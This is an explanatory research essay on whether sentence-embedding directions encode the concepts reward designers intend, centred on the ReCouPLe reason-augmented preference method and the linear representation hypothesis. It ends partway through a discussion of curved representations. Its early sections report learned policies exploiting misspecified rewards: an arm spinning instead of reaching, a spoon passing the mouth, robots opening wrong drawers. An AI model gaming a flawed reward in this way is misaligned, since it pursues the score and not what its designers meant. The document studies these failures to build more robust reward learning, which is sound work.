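# Do Sentence Embedding Directions Faithfully Encode the Concepts a Reward Designer Intends?

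## What would it take for one vector to stand for a concept?

A reward model is software, usually a neural network, that scores behaviour. Engineers train an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, to raise that score. When they cannot write down by hand what good behaviour is, they collect judgments from people and fit the reward model to those judgments. In some recent designs, the person also gives a reason in a short sentence, such as "because the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which determines which features of behaviour earn reward. Whether the agent learns what the person meant therefore depends on what information the numbers contain.

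### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual raw material is a comparison. A person looks at two trajectories (a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one attempt by a robot arm) and picks the better one. The reward model r gives each trajectory a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

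The probability that a person chooses one option over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 points gives about 88%, and a lead of 6 gives more than 99.7%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so different reward models can explain the same choices. Suppose a person always prefers the robot that picks the larger of two cubes, and in every training example the larger cube is red and the smaller one blue. A reward model that scores size and one that scores redness explain these choices equally well. Redness is a spurious feature here because it accompanies the preferred behaviour in the training data but is not why the person prefers it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz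 and colleagues, 2026) built this case in a robot simulator, with a program standing in for the person. A reward model trained on camera images and comparisons alone ranked 83.3% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same. When the experimenters swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 16.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was mostly rewarding redness.

Preference learning has long had this problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of it, on three simulated robot tasks. The reward model had more than 50,000 comparisons and every feature it needed. In a task called Reacher, where an arm has to bring its tip to a target, the learned reward agreed with 96.6% of held-out comparisons. But the agent trained on the learned reward succeeded only 10%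 of the time, against 83% for an agent trained on the true reward. The first agent folded its arm and spun. The learned reward scored the spinning arm much higher (45.0) than the arm that reached the target (3.4), so a weak training algorithm cannot explain the failure. In a feeding task, most training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Its score therefore kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head.

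Newer reward models still have the problem. In language models, preference learning can reward attributes that predict the labels without tracking quality (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026). *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five language reward models, including the top model on a standard benchmark, and all five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged. In robotics, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a robot to open the middle of several drawers using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera frames against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failed attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. In one layout of a stacking task, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. Ordinary accuracy checks had given little warning. On a scale where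 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Robometer scored 0.850 at telling successes from failures in general, but only 0.539 at telling successes from wrong-drawer attempts.

A stated reason could in principle settle which feature led someone to prefer one option over another, when the comparison alone doesn't. For example, "because the cube is larger" mentions size but not colour. But a reward model computes with numbers, so the sentence has to be converted into numbers first.

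### Sentences as vectors

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text, an image or a stretch of behaviour into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's embedding. A sentence's embedding is also called its sentence vector. An embedding can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The dot product compares two arrows by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both arrows, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If all arrows have length 1, the two measures are the same.

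A three-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. The first number stands for size, the second for redness, and the third for whatever all cube scenes have in common, though the entries of a real embedding have no such labels. A trajectory in which the robot picks a large red cube is (1, 1, 1), and one with a small blue cube is (−1, −1, 1). One hypothetical text encoder turns "the cube is larger" into (2, 1, 2), and another turns it into (1, 2, 2). The dot product of (2, 1, 2) with the large red trajectory is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The two vectors have lengths 3 and 1.73, so their cosine similarity is 0.96. With the dot product as the reward, the scores are as follows.

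| Cube the robot picks | Trajectory vector | Score with (2, 1, 2) | Score with (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red (training) | (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Small blue (training) | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Large blue (after the swap) | (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Small red (after the swap) | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 |

The two sentence vectors give identical scores on the training scenes, so no comparison in the training data can distinguish them. After the swap, the Bradley–Terry probability that the person prefers the large cube is 88% with (2, 1, 2) and 12% with (1, 2, 2), even though the two vectors are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.89.

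### Three ways to get a direction from language

A reward model needs to get from language a direction in this space along which the concept increases. The simplest choice is the unmodified vector of one sentence. CLIP, a widely used vision-language encoder, works this way. It pairs a text encoder with an image encoder, trained so that matching captions and pictures get similar vectors. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes the vector of a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" as a ready-made linear classifier. The dot product of that vector with a picture's vector is the picture's score for "cat". The paper also points out that the same prompt has to work on combinations that training data rarely contain, such as a large blue cube for a reward model that has only seen large red ones.

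A single sentence vector also encodes everything else in the sentence. Subtracting the vector of a second sentence removes what the two share, leaving a difference vector. If "the cube is smaller" is (−2, 1, 2) in the toy space, subtracting it from (2, 1, 2) leaves (4, 0, 0), which encodes only size. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to single words. It defined a size scale as the vector of "large" minus the vector of "small", and estimated the size of animals from where their names fell along it. Similarly, *DOS* (2025), a paper on image generation, reports that adding the difference between the CLIP vectors for "Arctic" and "Desert" to the vector for "A camel" changes the desert behind the camel into an arctic scene and keeps the camel.

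*Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (Bux, Rios and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the subtraction helps. Six vision-language encoders ranked grey 3D objects along word pairs that could apply to a shape, such as elegant–messy, and pairs that could not, such as loud–quiet. With difference vectors, the average rank correlation between encoders was 0.36 for the applicable pairs and 0.14 for the irrelevant ones. With the vector of one word alone, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.21, so the gap shrank from 0.22 to 0.06. These correlations measure agreement between encoders, which is a weaker test than agreement with people.

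Subtraction does not guarantee a clean direction, however. Grand and colleagues calculated nine differences for each feature. For size, they used every pairing of "large", "big" and "huge" with "small", "little" and "tiny". The mean cosine similarity between one difference and the average of the other eight was only 0.533, equivalent to an angle of nearly 58 degrees. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" to refine a reward, but warned that they could not be sure it holds all the relevant information.

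A fitted direction, or linear probe, comes from labelled examples rather than the wording of a sentence. Fein and colleagues average the vectors of the positive examples, subtract the average of the negative examples, and scale the result to length 1. Flaws in the examples carry over to the direction. A direction fitted to the training scenes in the table would point along (2, 2, 0), weighting size and redness equally, so the large and small cubes would get the same score after the colour swap.

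Small samples are a further difficulty. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, fitted directions to human ratings of properties such as size and danger, mostly with about 50 rated words in a space of 300 or more dimensions. Every direction matched its ratings perfectly, even when they scrambled the ratings. In one standard set of word vectors, fitted directions correctly ordered 54% of pairs involving words held out from the fit, little better than chance. Difference vectors correctly ordered 64%, and a combination of the two 80%.

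### Frozen and trained encoders

A direction in the text encoder's space becomes a reward only when something compares behaviour with it. Two designs make this comparison, and they require different things from the text encoder.

Rocamonde and colleagues use CLIP with both encoders frozen, meaning that their weights do not change. The text encoder turns a sentence into one vector, the image encoder turns a picture of the current state into another, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two. The method uses no human comparisons. Once the designer writes the sentence, the geometry that CLIP learned from captioned pictures fixes the reward, and the designer can change only the wording or the reward formula. The vector for "the cube is larger" therefore has to point to where the image encoder puts pictures of larger cubes. Bux and colleagues note that, for difference vectors, this rests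 on the assumption that text and image vectors move in roughly parallel directions when the same concept changes.

Hwang and colleagues freeze only the text encoder, a language model called T5. A second network, the trajectory encoder, turns the robot's behaviour into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is the dot product of φ(τ) with the vector of the task description. The same text encoder turns the reason into a vector, which serves as an axis for splitting φ(τ). T5 learned from text, so its space has no prior place for robot trajectories, and the trajectory encoder has to learn from comparisons where to put them.

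Suppose all sentence vectors were rotated together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If both encoders were frozen, the sentences would no longer line up with the pictures they describe, and the reward would become meaningless. A trained trajectory encoder could learn to rotate its own output in the same way, leaving every dot product unchanged. The absolute direction of a sentence vector therefore does not matter in this design. However, training cannot change the lengths of the sentence vectors or the angles between them. If "the cube is larger" and "the cube is smaller" have nearly the same vector, a trajectory that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other. The trajectory encoder can amplify the small difference that remains, but only if doing so helps it fit the training data.

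Training can also cause a failure outside the text encoder. If every larger cube in the training data is red, the trajectory encoder can satisfy the comparisons by encoding redness along the vector for "the cube is larger", even if the sentence vector itself is perfect.

### What "faithful" means

A vector is faithful to the concept its author intended if the score rises with that concept, the vector differs from the opposite concept's vector, and other features don't affect the score. Work on language reward models has used similar criteria. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains on pairs of answers that differ in one attribute that matters. It also trains on pairs that differ only in attributes that don't matter, which it labels as ties. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise requires that the reward not depend on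 attributes, such as length, that have no causal effect on the true reward.

A score that rises with the concept is necessary but not sufficient. In the table, even the bad vector (1, 2, 2) gives a large cube 2 points more than a small cube of the same colour. It fails because redness is worth 4 points, so a small red cube scores higher than a large blue one. A test that varied size but held colour fixed would miss this failure.

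Opposites need a separate check because different people may want opposite things. If one person writes "because the cube is smaller", another writes "because the cube is larger", and the two sentences produce almost the same vector, at least one of them gets the wrong reward. Bux and colleagues left out pairs such as "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" because the text vectors of the two words are nearly identical. The information that distinguishes opposites may still be present, however. In Pythia, a family of open language models, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity stops separating synonyms from antonyms after the first layer, but a fitted probe can still recognise antonyms, even in small models. This helps only designers who fit a probe instead of using the raw sentence vector.

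A vector that ignores other features must be perpendicular to their directions, but concept directions in language models often are not perpendicular. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from differences between antonyms. When they moved a word's internal vector along one axis, the model's ratings of that word also shifted on other axes, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. These overlaps matched the associations in human survey responses, where people tend to rate the same things high on related scales. An encoder can therefore reproduce ordinary usage accurately and still be unsuitable for a designer who wants to reward one property without rewarding those usually associated with it.

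## How does a stated reason become an axis in a reward model, and did it work?

Hwang and colleagues call their reward model ReCouPLe, short for "Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning". It learns to explain each preference by where the two trajectories lie along the axis given by the reason's sentence vector. The damage a flawed vector could do and what the experiments can show about meaning both depend on how the model uses the vector in its calculations.

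### From named features to sentence vectors

The idea that explanations can separate features that always occur together predates this use of sentence vectors. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), agents in simulated 2D and 3D worlds learned tasks in which several features predicted reward equally well. Agents that also learned to predict explanations in language generalised better when those features no longer occurred together. The agents only had to predict the explanations, so the method did not rely on the direction of a sentence vector.

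*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used reasons to create new training data. Its reward models work on a short list of hand-designed features, such as the colour, shape and weight of a mushroom. A person picks the better of two mushrooms and describes which features mattered. The method infers that the other features did not matter, swaps their values between the two mushrooms and keeps the label. In the cube example, someone who prefers a large red cube to a small blue one because of its size also supplies a comparison that a confounded data set lacks, in which a large blue cube beats a small red one. In a study with 36 participants, reward models trained on such answers were more accurate than models trained on choices alone, and describing the relevant features did not take people significantly longer.

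The swap needs a list of features and a way to exchange them, and a camera image has neither. One alternative is to train a separate output of the network to predict reason labels from a fixed set. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) does this in a navigation system. Another is to use a sentence vector in place of the feature.

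Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, represented feedback such as "Move higher" and "Move lower" as sentence vectors. They trained a trajectory encoder φ so that, when a sentence describes the change from trajectory A to trajectory B, its vector has a positive dot product with φ(B) − φ(A). If the text encoder gave "Move higher" and "Move lower" the same vector, the model could do no better than guessing on height. With the text encoder, T5, frozen, the sign was right for 76.3% of test samples in one simulator and 73.4% in another. Training T5 as well raised these figures to 84.9% and 82.9%. A trained trajectory encoder can therefore make good use of frozen T5 vectors, though freezing T5 lowered accuracy by about nine points in this case.

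### Splitting the reward along a reason

ReCouPLe feeds the frozen T5 two sentences. The task description, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere", gives the task vector θ, and the reason, such as "the cube is larger", gives the reason vector ψ. The trajectory encoder turns each state and action into a vector and combines these over time into φ. In this notation, the reward is

r = φ·θ

The reason does not appear in this formula. It affects the reward only by shaping φ during training, and the finished reward model needs just the task description.

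During training, the method splits φ into a part parallel to ψ and a remainder perpendicular to it:

φ∥ = ((φ·ψ) / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The dot product of each part with θ then splits the reward r into the sum of a reason-aligned reward r∥ = φ∥·θ and a residual reward r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. For a comparison where the person preferred A to B, let Δ be A's value minus B's. Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula written for a difference in scores.

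The reason loss is −log σ(Δr∥). It is small only when the reason-aligned reward predicts the person's choice without help from the residual.

This loss alone does not stop the residual from rewarding redness, so Hwang and colleagues propose two remedies. The equality variant, ReCouPLe-EC, adds the penalty (Δr⊥)², which pushes both trajectories in a comparison toward the same residual reward. Suppose size gives the preferred cube a lead of 2 through r∥, and redness adds a lead of 1 through r⊥. The reason loss is only 0.13, but the equality penalty is 1, and training can reduce it by removing redness from the residual. The inequality variant, ReCouPLe-IC, instead uses −log σ(Δr∥ − Δr⊥) together with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward. In the same example, σ(2 − 1) is 73% and the total lead of 3 gives 95%, so both losses are already fairly low. Redness can still add reward as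 long as the stated reason adds more. Hwang and colleagues recommend the inequality variant for data in which the trajectories differ in many legitimate ways besides the stated reason.

The equality penalty restricts only one number, the residual reward, and does not constrain the rest of φ⊥. The encoder can still represent colour in any direction perpendicular to θ, where it has no effect on the reward for that task.

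The last term, the ratio regulariser, is

max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term stays at zero until the reason-aligned part exceeds a fraction α of the reward's total magnitude. It keeps the encoder from moving the whole reward onto the reason axis. Together with the equality penalty, it favours a residual reward that is sizeable but the same for both trajectories, like a bonus that both receive. Hwang and colleagues do not report the value of α.

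### What the angle between the sentences does

Substituting φ∥ into the reason-aligned reward gives

r∥ = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / |ψ|²

Now let c be the cosine similarity of the reason vector and the task vector. The length of ψ cancels out, and

r∥ = c |θ| × (φ·ψ / |ψ|)

The factor in brackets is the trajectory's position along the reason axis, which the encoder can learn. The factor c depends only on T5 and the wording of the two sentences, and training cannot change it. The residual, φ·θ⊥, also combines a factor the encoder can learn, φ, with a fixed one, θ⊥. Here θ⊥ is the part of θ perpendicular to ψ, with length |θ|√(1 − c²).

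The table shows the consequences for a task vector of length 1 when the preferred trajectory lies 2 units further along the reason axis than the rejected one.

| Cosine c of reason and task | Lead in reason-aligned reward | Probability of the preferred choice from that lead | Length of θ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 87% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
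| −0.5 | −1.0 | 27% | 0.87 |

At a cosine of 0.95, the residual part of θ has 31% of the full length. The equality penalty squares the residual difference, so the same difference in φ along θ⊥ is penalized about a tenth as much as it would be at a cosine of 0. As the cosine approaches 1, the reason-aligned reward becomes the whole reward, and the reason loss becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss of a model that ignores reasons.

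A cosine c near 0 causes the opposite problem. The encoder can compensate for a small c by spreading trajectories further apart along ψ, but at c = 0.1 it has to spread them ten times as far as at c = 1. At exactly 0, spreading them further doesn't help, because the reason-aligned reward is zero for every trajectory. The loss stays at log 2 (about 0.69), and training gets no signal from the reason.

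If the cosine between a reason and a task is negative, the reason loss falls when the preferred trajectory lies lower on the reason axis. The encoder would learn to move trajectories with the larger cube away from the vector of "the cube is larger". Within one task the reward could still be correct, because a low position times a negative cosine gives a high reward. But if the same reason had a positive cosine with a second task, the two tasks would train the encoder to move these trajectories in opposite directions along the axis, and sharing an axis between tasks is one of the method's main claimed advantages.

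Sentence vectors tend to point in similar directions, so a cosine that is too high is the more likely problem. T5 outputs one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and software has to combine these into a single vector, for example by averaging. The method used affects every angle between sentence vectors. Hwang and colleagues state only that they used a pretrained T5. They do not report its size, how they combined the token vectors, whether they rescaled the result, or the cosines between their reasons and task descriptions. The README of their code repository does not give these details either, so it is unclear which row of the table describes their experiments.

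Their main comparison method, Reason-Feature Preference (RFP), does not depend on c in this way. It adapts the method of Peng and colleagues by replacing a hand-designed feature with the reason vector. *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier version of the work by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, gives the RFP loss. RFP assigns each trajectory a reason score q = φ·ψ and adds a weighted Bradley–Terry loss on q to the one on the reward. Preferred trajectories therefore have to lie higher on the reason axis, whatever the angle between the sentences. However, RFP does not restrict how other features affect the reward, so the encoder can represent size along ψ, as the reason score requires, and still let redness raise φ·θ.

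### Larger cubes with swapped colours

The main robustness test uses four tasks in the ManiSkill robot simulator, where an arm must pick, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in the Place and Push tasks. The test scenes reverse the colours. In the standard version, the model receives the colour, size and position of each cube as numbers, in random order. Each task has 1,000 comparisons between short segments of behaviour. A program always labels the segment with the larger cube as preferred, and the reason is always "the cube is larger". The table gives the share of comparisons that each reward model ranked correctly after the colour swap, averaged over three training runs. The multi-task baseline has the same reward formula as the other models but does not use the reasons.

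| Method | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task baseline | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| RFP | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

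With two training tasks, the equality variant beat the baseline by 22 points on Pick and 12 on Place. With four, its average lead across the tasks was only about one and a half points (0.878 against 0.864). The extra tasks raised the baseline's scores on Pick and Place but lowered the equality variant's, which also fell below the baseline on Pull. The inequality variant averaged 0.819 with four tasks. It scored below the baseline on Place in both settings, and on Pick and Pull with four tasks.

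The gains are larger and more consistent when the model works from camera images. With Pick and Push as the two training tasks, the equality variant raised accuracy from 0.167 to 0.707 on Pick and from 0.673 to 0.987 on Push. With four tasks, it scored at least 0.960 on each, while the baseline ranged from 0.533 to 0.867. But RFP also did well on images. It raised four-task accuracy from 0.533 to 0.807 on Pick and from 0.587 to 0.833 on Pull, more than 60% of the equality variant's improvement. Much of the benefit on images therefore came from having a reason score, and the rest came from the projection.

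The earlier version also varied the weight of the ratio regulariser in the two-task image test. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made little difference to the equality variant, but it changed the inequality variant's result from 0.653 to 0.927 on Push and from 0.560 to 0.433 on Pick. That version's claim that the method is robust to this setting therefore holds only for the equality variant.

An ablation, in which the experimenters remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, suggests that ReCouPLe depends mainly on the equality penalty. The full method averaged 0.872 after the colour swap with two tasks and 0.878 with four. Without the penalty, the averages fell to 0.726 and 0.745. Removing the ratio regulariser as well changed little (0.727 and 0.730), and Hwang and colleagues did not report a model that lacks only the regulariser. With four tasks, the model without the penalty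 scored well below the baseline that never receives a reason (0.864). In that setting, training the reason axis to explain the preferences made the model worse unless the equality penalty also kept the residual from influencing them.

In the two-task setting, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised the equality variant to 0.913 on Pick, RFP to 0.760, and the inequality variant to 0.793. The extra data did not help the equality variant on Place, where it went from 0.940 to 0.920. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, the equality variant still scored 0.783 on Pick and 0.940 on Place. This is encouraging for anyone who pays people to write reasons, but one would expect it when every reason is the same sentence, since the missing ones would have added no information.

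Hwang and colleagues then scored recorded trajectories with the learned rewards and trained robot controllers on the scores. In the colour-swapped scenes, controllers trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the baselines' rewards, most noticeably on Pick and Pull. The advantage on Pull is a little puzzling because, with four tasks, both ReCouPLe variants ranked Pull comparisons less accurately than the baseline did.

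### What one constant reason can show

The reason is the same in every comparison, so its vector gives the model no information that distinguishes one comparison from another. Because of this design, the results are not evidence that the vector of "the cube is larger" contains the concept of size and that ReCouPLe extracts it.

If we replace the part of the reason vector ψ that is perpendicular to all the task vectors with a random perpendicular vector of the same length, the result is nonsense as a sentence but has the same cosine with every task description. A rotation of the space turns ψ into this new vector and leaves every task vector in place. The trajectory encoder can learn to rotate its output to match, so it can reach exactly the same loss with the new vector and give each trajectory the same reward as it would with ψ. Apart from chance and the details of the training algorithm,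 the nonsense vector should work just as well. So should "the cube is heavier", if its cosines with the task descriptions matched those of ψ, and the encoder would then put size on the axis for heaviness.

If the wording of the reason does not lead the model to use size, the most likely cause is the choice of tasks. The larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others, so size is the only property of the cubes that predicts the preference in the same way in every task. A single axis shared by all tasks favours such a property. Hwang and colleagues describe the method as extracting what is common to tasks with different links between colour and size. Every ReCouPLe model in the cube experiments was trained on at least two tasks with opposite colours. But if the larger cube had been red in all of them, putting redness on the reason axis would have satisfied the same losses.

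Hwang and colleagues report no control with a random or mismatched reason vector. A purely random vector would be a misleading control. In 768 dimensions, a common size for text encoders, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, so a random reason would shrink the reason-aligned reward to almost nothing. The model would probably do badly, and the experimenter might conclude that meaning matters when only the angle had changed. The replacement vector therefore has to keep the original reason's cosines with the task vectors. With four tasks, this fixes only four numbers and leaves hundreds of dimensions to randomize.

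In related robotics work, such controls can come out either way. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) found that random task vectors consistently did worse than language vectors. *LIV* (2023), which trains a vision-language encoder for robots, replaced instruction vectors with one-hot codes, which are all zeros except for a single 1 that identifies the task. On the Meta-World benchmark, all the baseline encoders did worse with real instructions than with these codes, possibly because their vectors for different instructions were too similar. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), replacing the instruction with a learned constant cut success to about 9%, roughly the chance level, where one scene allowed ten different goals. Where the scene already identified the task, the same change raised success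 by 2.7 points. One-hot codes would be a poor control for ReCouPLe, however, because codes for different sentences are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, which switches off the reason loss.

Varying the wording tests more directly whether a reason's meaning matters. Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, among them "cube is bigger", "red cube is larger", "larger cube is picked" and "smaller cube is not picked". The equality variant's accuracy improved slightly, from 0.820 to 0.867 on Pick and from 0.940 to 0.967 on Place. The inequality variant hardly changed, going from 0.633 to 0.620 on Pick and from 0.807 to 0.820 on Place. The method evidently does not depend on one exact sentence. Yet the equality variant improved even though some paraphrases name the colour that misleads the model, which fits the view that the content of the sentence had little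 effect.

The paraphrases also include negations, but no reason favours the smaller cube. The results would be the same even if T5 gave "smaller cube is not picked" and "smaller cube is picked" the same vector, because the second sentence never occurs. Testing whether T5 distinguishes opposites would require some comparisons that prefer the smaller cube and give that as the reason. Yang and colleagues' feedback does contain opposites, but they report overall accuracy without separating out the errors where the encoder confused them.

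### Many reasons on Meta-World

The experiments on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, are better evidence because different comparisons come with different reasons. The benchmark's reward adds up components such as grasping, lifting and avoiding a wall. A program labeled the segment with the higher total as preferred, then drew a reason at random, with a component more likely to be chosen the further the preferred segment led on it. If lifting and grip were the only components, and the preferred segment led by 2 on lifting and tied on grip, the reason would concern lifting 88% of the time. The reasons include "lifts puck cleanly", "guides puck past wall" and "maintains firm grip on puck", and some are used for several tasks.

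The rotation argument is much weaker here. A nonsense replacement would have to preserve the cosines among all the reasons and between the reasons and the task vectors, so it would preserve most of the information T5 encodes about how the sentences relate. If T5 put two unrelated reasons close together, the model could not easily give them different features.

The models trained on three tasks with 2,000 comparisons each. Transfer was tested on a fourth task, Pick-Place, for which the models had no comparisons.

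| Method | Push | Push-Wall | Pick-Place-Wall | Pick-Place (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task baseline | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.577 | 0.547 |
| RFP | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.647 | 0.553 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.650 | 0.663 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.893 | 0.823 | 0.657 | 0.627 |

On the held-out task, the equality variant gained 11.6 points over the baseline and the inequality variant gained 8. Both scored lower than the baseline on Push-Wall, by 5 and 7 points, and the equality variant was a point lower on Push. The held-out test set has only 100 comparisons, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 5 points from the choice of comparisons alone. Testing every method on the same comparisons removes some of that error, but a gain of this size still needs to be confirmed on a larger test set. An accuracy of 66% is also modest. Even so, controllers trained on the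 ReCouPLe rewards did better on the new task than those trained on the baselines' rewards, and reward accuracy and controller success correlated at 0.924 across the Meta-World results.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model combines what it learned about the training tasks, roughly as Pick-Place-Wall minus the difference between Push-Wall and Push. That would require the T5 vectors of the task descriptions to be related in the same way, but the researchers do not report whether they are. The new task's vector is a direct input to the reward, so its position relative to the training tasks matters for every method in the table, including the baseline without reasons.

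The earlier version of the work divided the tasks differently, with Push held out, and got a different pattern. The baseline scored 0.328, RFP 0.695, the equality variant 0.718 and the inequality variant 0.789. RFP's plain reason score accounted for about 80% of the best variant's gain, whereas in the later experiment it contributed almost nothing. But something had clearly gone wrong with the baseline, which scored 0.327 on Push-Wall, a task it had trained on, while a model trained on Push-Wall alone reached 0.786. The large gap on the held-out task therefore reflects that failure more than the value of reasons. The two versions don't settle how much the projection adds to a plain reason score.

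Another test combined several reasons with a misleading visual cue. In Push, the preferred trajectories had a blue background and the rejected ones a grey background, while in Push-Wall the colours were reversed. There were four reasons for one task and five for the other, and none concerned the background. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the multi-task baseline ranked 36.7% of Push comparisons and 22.7% of Push-Wall comparisons correctly. The equality variant reached 71.3% and 76.0%, and the inequality variant 79.3% and 90.0%. This is the most convincing result for the inequality variant, and it is consistent with the advice to use that variant when reasons vary.

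But this test has the same weakness as the cube experiments: the misleading colour reverses between tasks, so a shared axis could expose it whatever the sentences meant. The rejected trajectories also came from a controller with ten times as much random noise, so they were probably worse in nearly every respect. If so, almost any of the reasons would have suited almost any comparison. Hwang and colleagues report neither an RFP result for this test nor a model trained with the reasons shuffled among the comparisons of each task. Shuffling would keep the same sentences and angles but break the link between what a sentence means and the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

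## Do encoders store concepts as directions?

ReCouPLe uses a sentence vector as an axis, and rewards built on CLIP use one as a scoring direction. Both designs assume that a concept such as size corresponds to a direction in the encoder's space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known example comes from early word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 papers that used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. According to the survey, the early evidence depended heavily on the test. GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and less than 30% on a larger one.

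### Separate claims under one name

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. In the shared-direction version, pairs that differ only in one concept differ by parallel vectors, so "large cube" minus "small cube" points the same way as "large dog" minus "small dog". In the read-out version, a linear probe can predict the concept from the vector. In the steering version, adding a suitable vector inside a model changes the concept in its output without changing other concepts.

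A probe can detect a concept even when the concept does not move every object's vector in the same direction. Suppose every small object's vector has 0 as its first entry, and growing larger adds (1, 5, 0) to a cube's vector and (1, 0, 5) to a dog's. The first entry then separates large from small perfectly, but the two changes have a cosine similarity of only 0.04.

A probe may also learn more than the intended concept. Park and colleagues imagine training data in which French text is disproportionately about men, so that a probe for French also picks up maleness. This is the same problem as with the red cubes. Finally, a probe cannot show that the network uses the information it detects. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the claim that a feature can be read from a vector and the claim that later computation depends on that feature, which requires an intervention to test.

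A reward model computes the reward directly from a frozen encoder's output, so the reward does not depend on what the original network would have done with that output. Steering experiments are therefore the least relevant evidence for a reward designer, who needs to know whether a direction taken from a sentence works as a probe.

### Where the hypothesis holds and where it fails

Lee and colleagues list many features that researchers have found as directions in language models, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. Whether a linear probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the black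 and white labels would have concluded that the network did not store the board linearly.

Other features lie on curves. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which makes sense because Monday follows Sunday. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the direction from one day to the next turns by about 51 degrees at each step. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday therefore point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90, so no single direction means "one day later". A linear probe could still pick out Tuesday, because Tuesday has the highest dot product with the direction from the circle's center to its own position. In three language models, the numbers used in two-digit addition lie on a spiral, and in a fourth, the elements of the periodic table lie on one.

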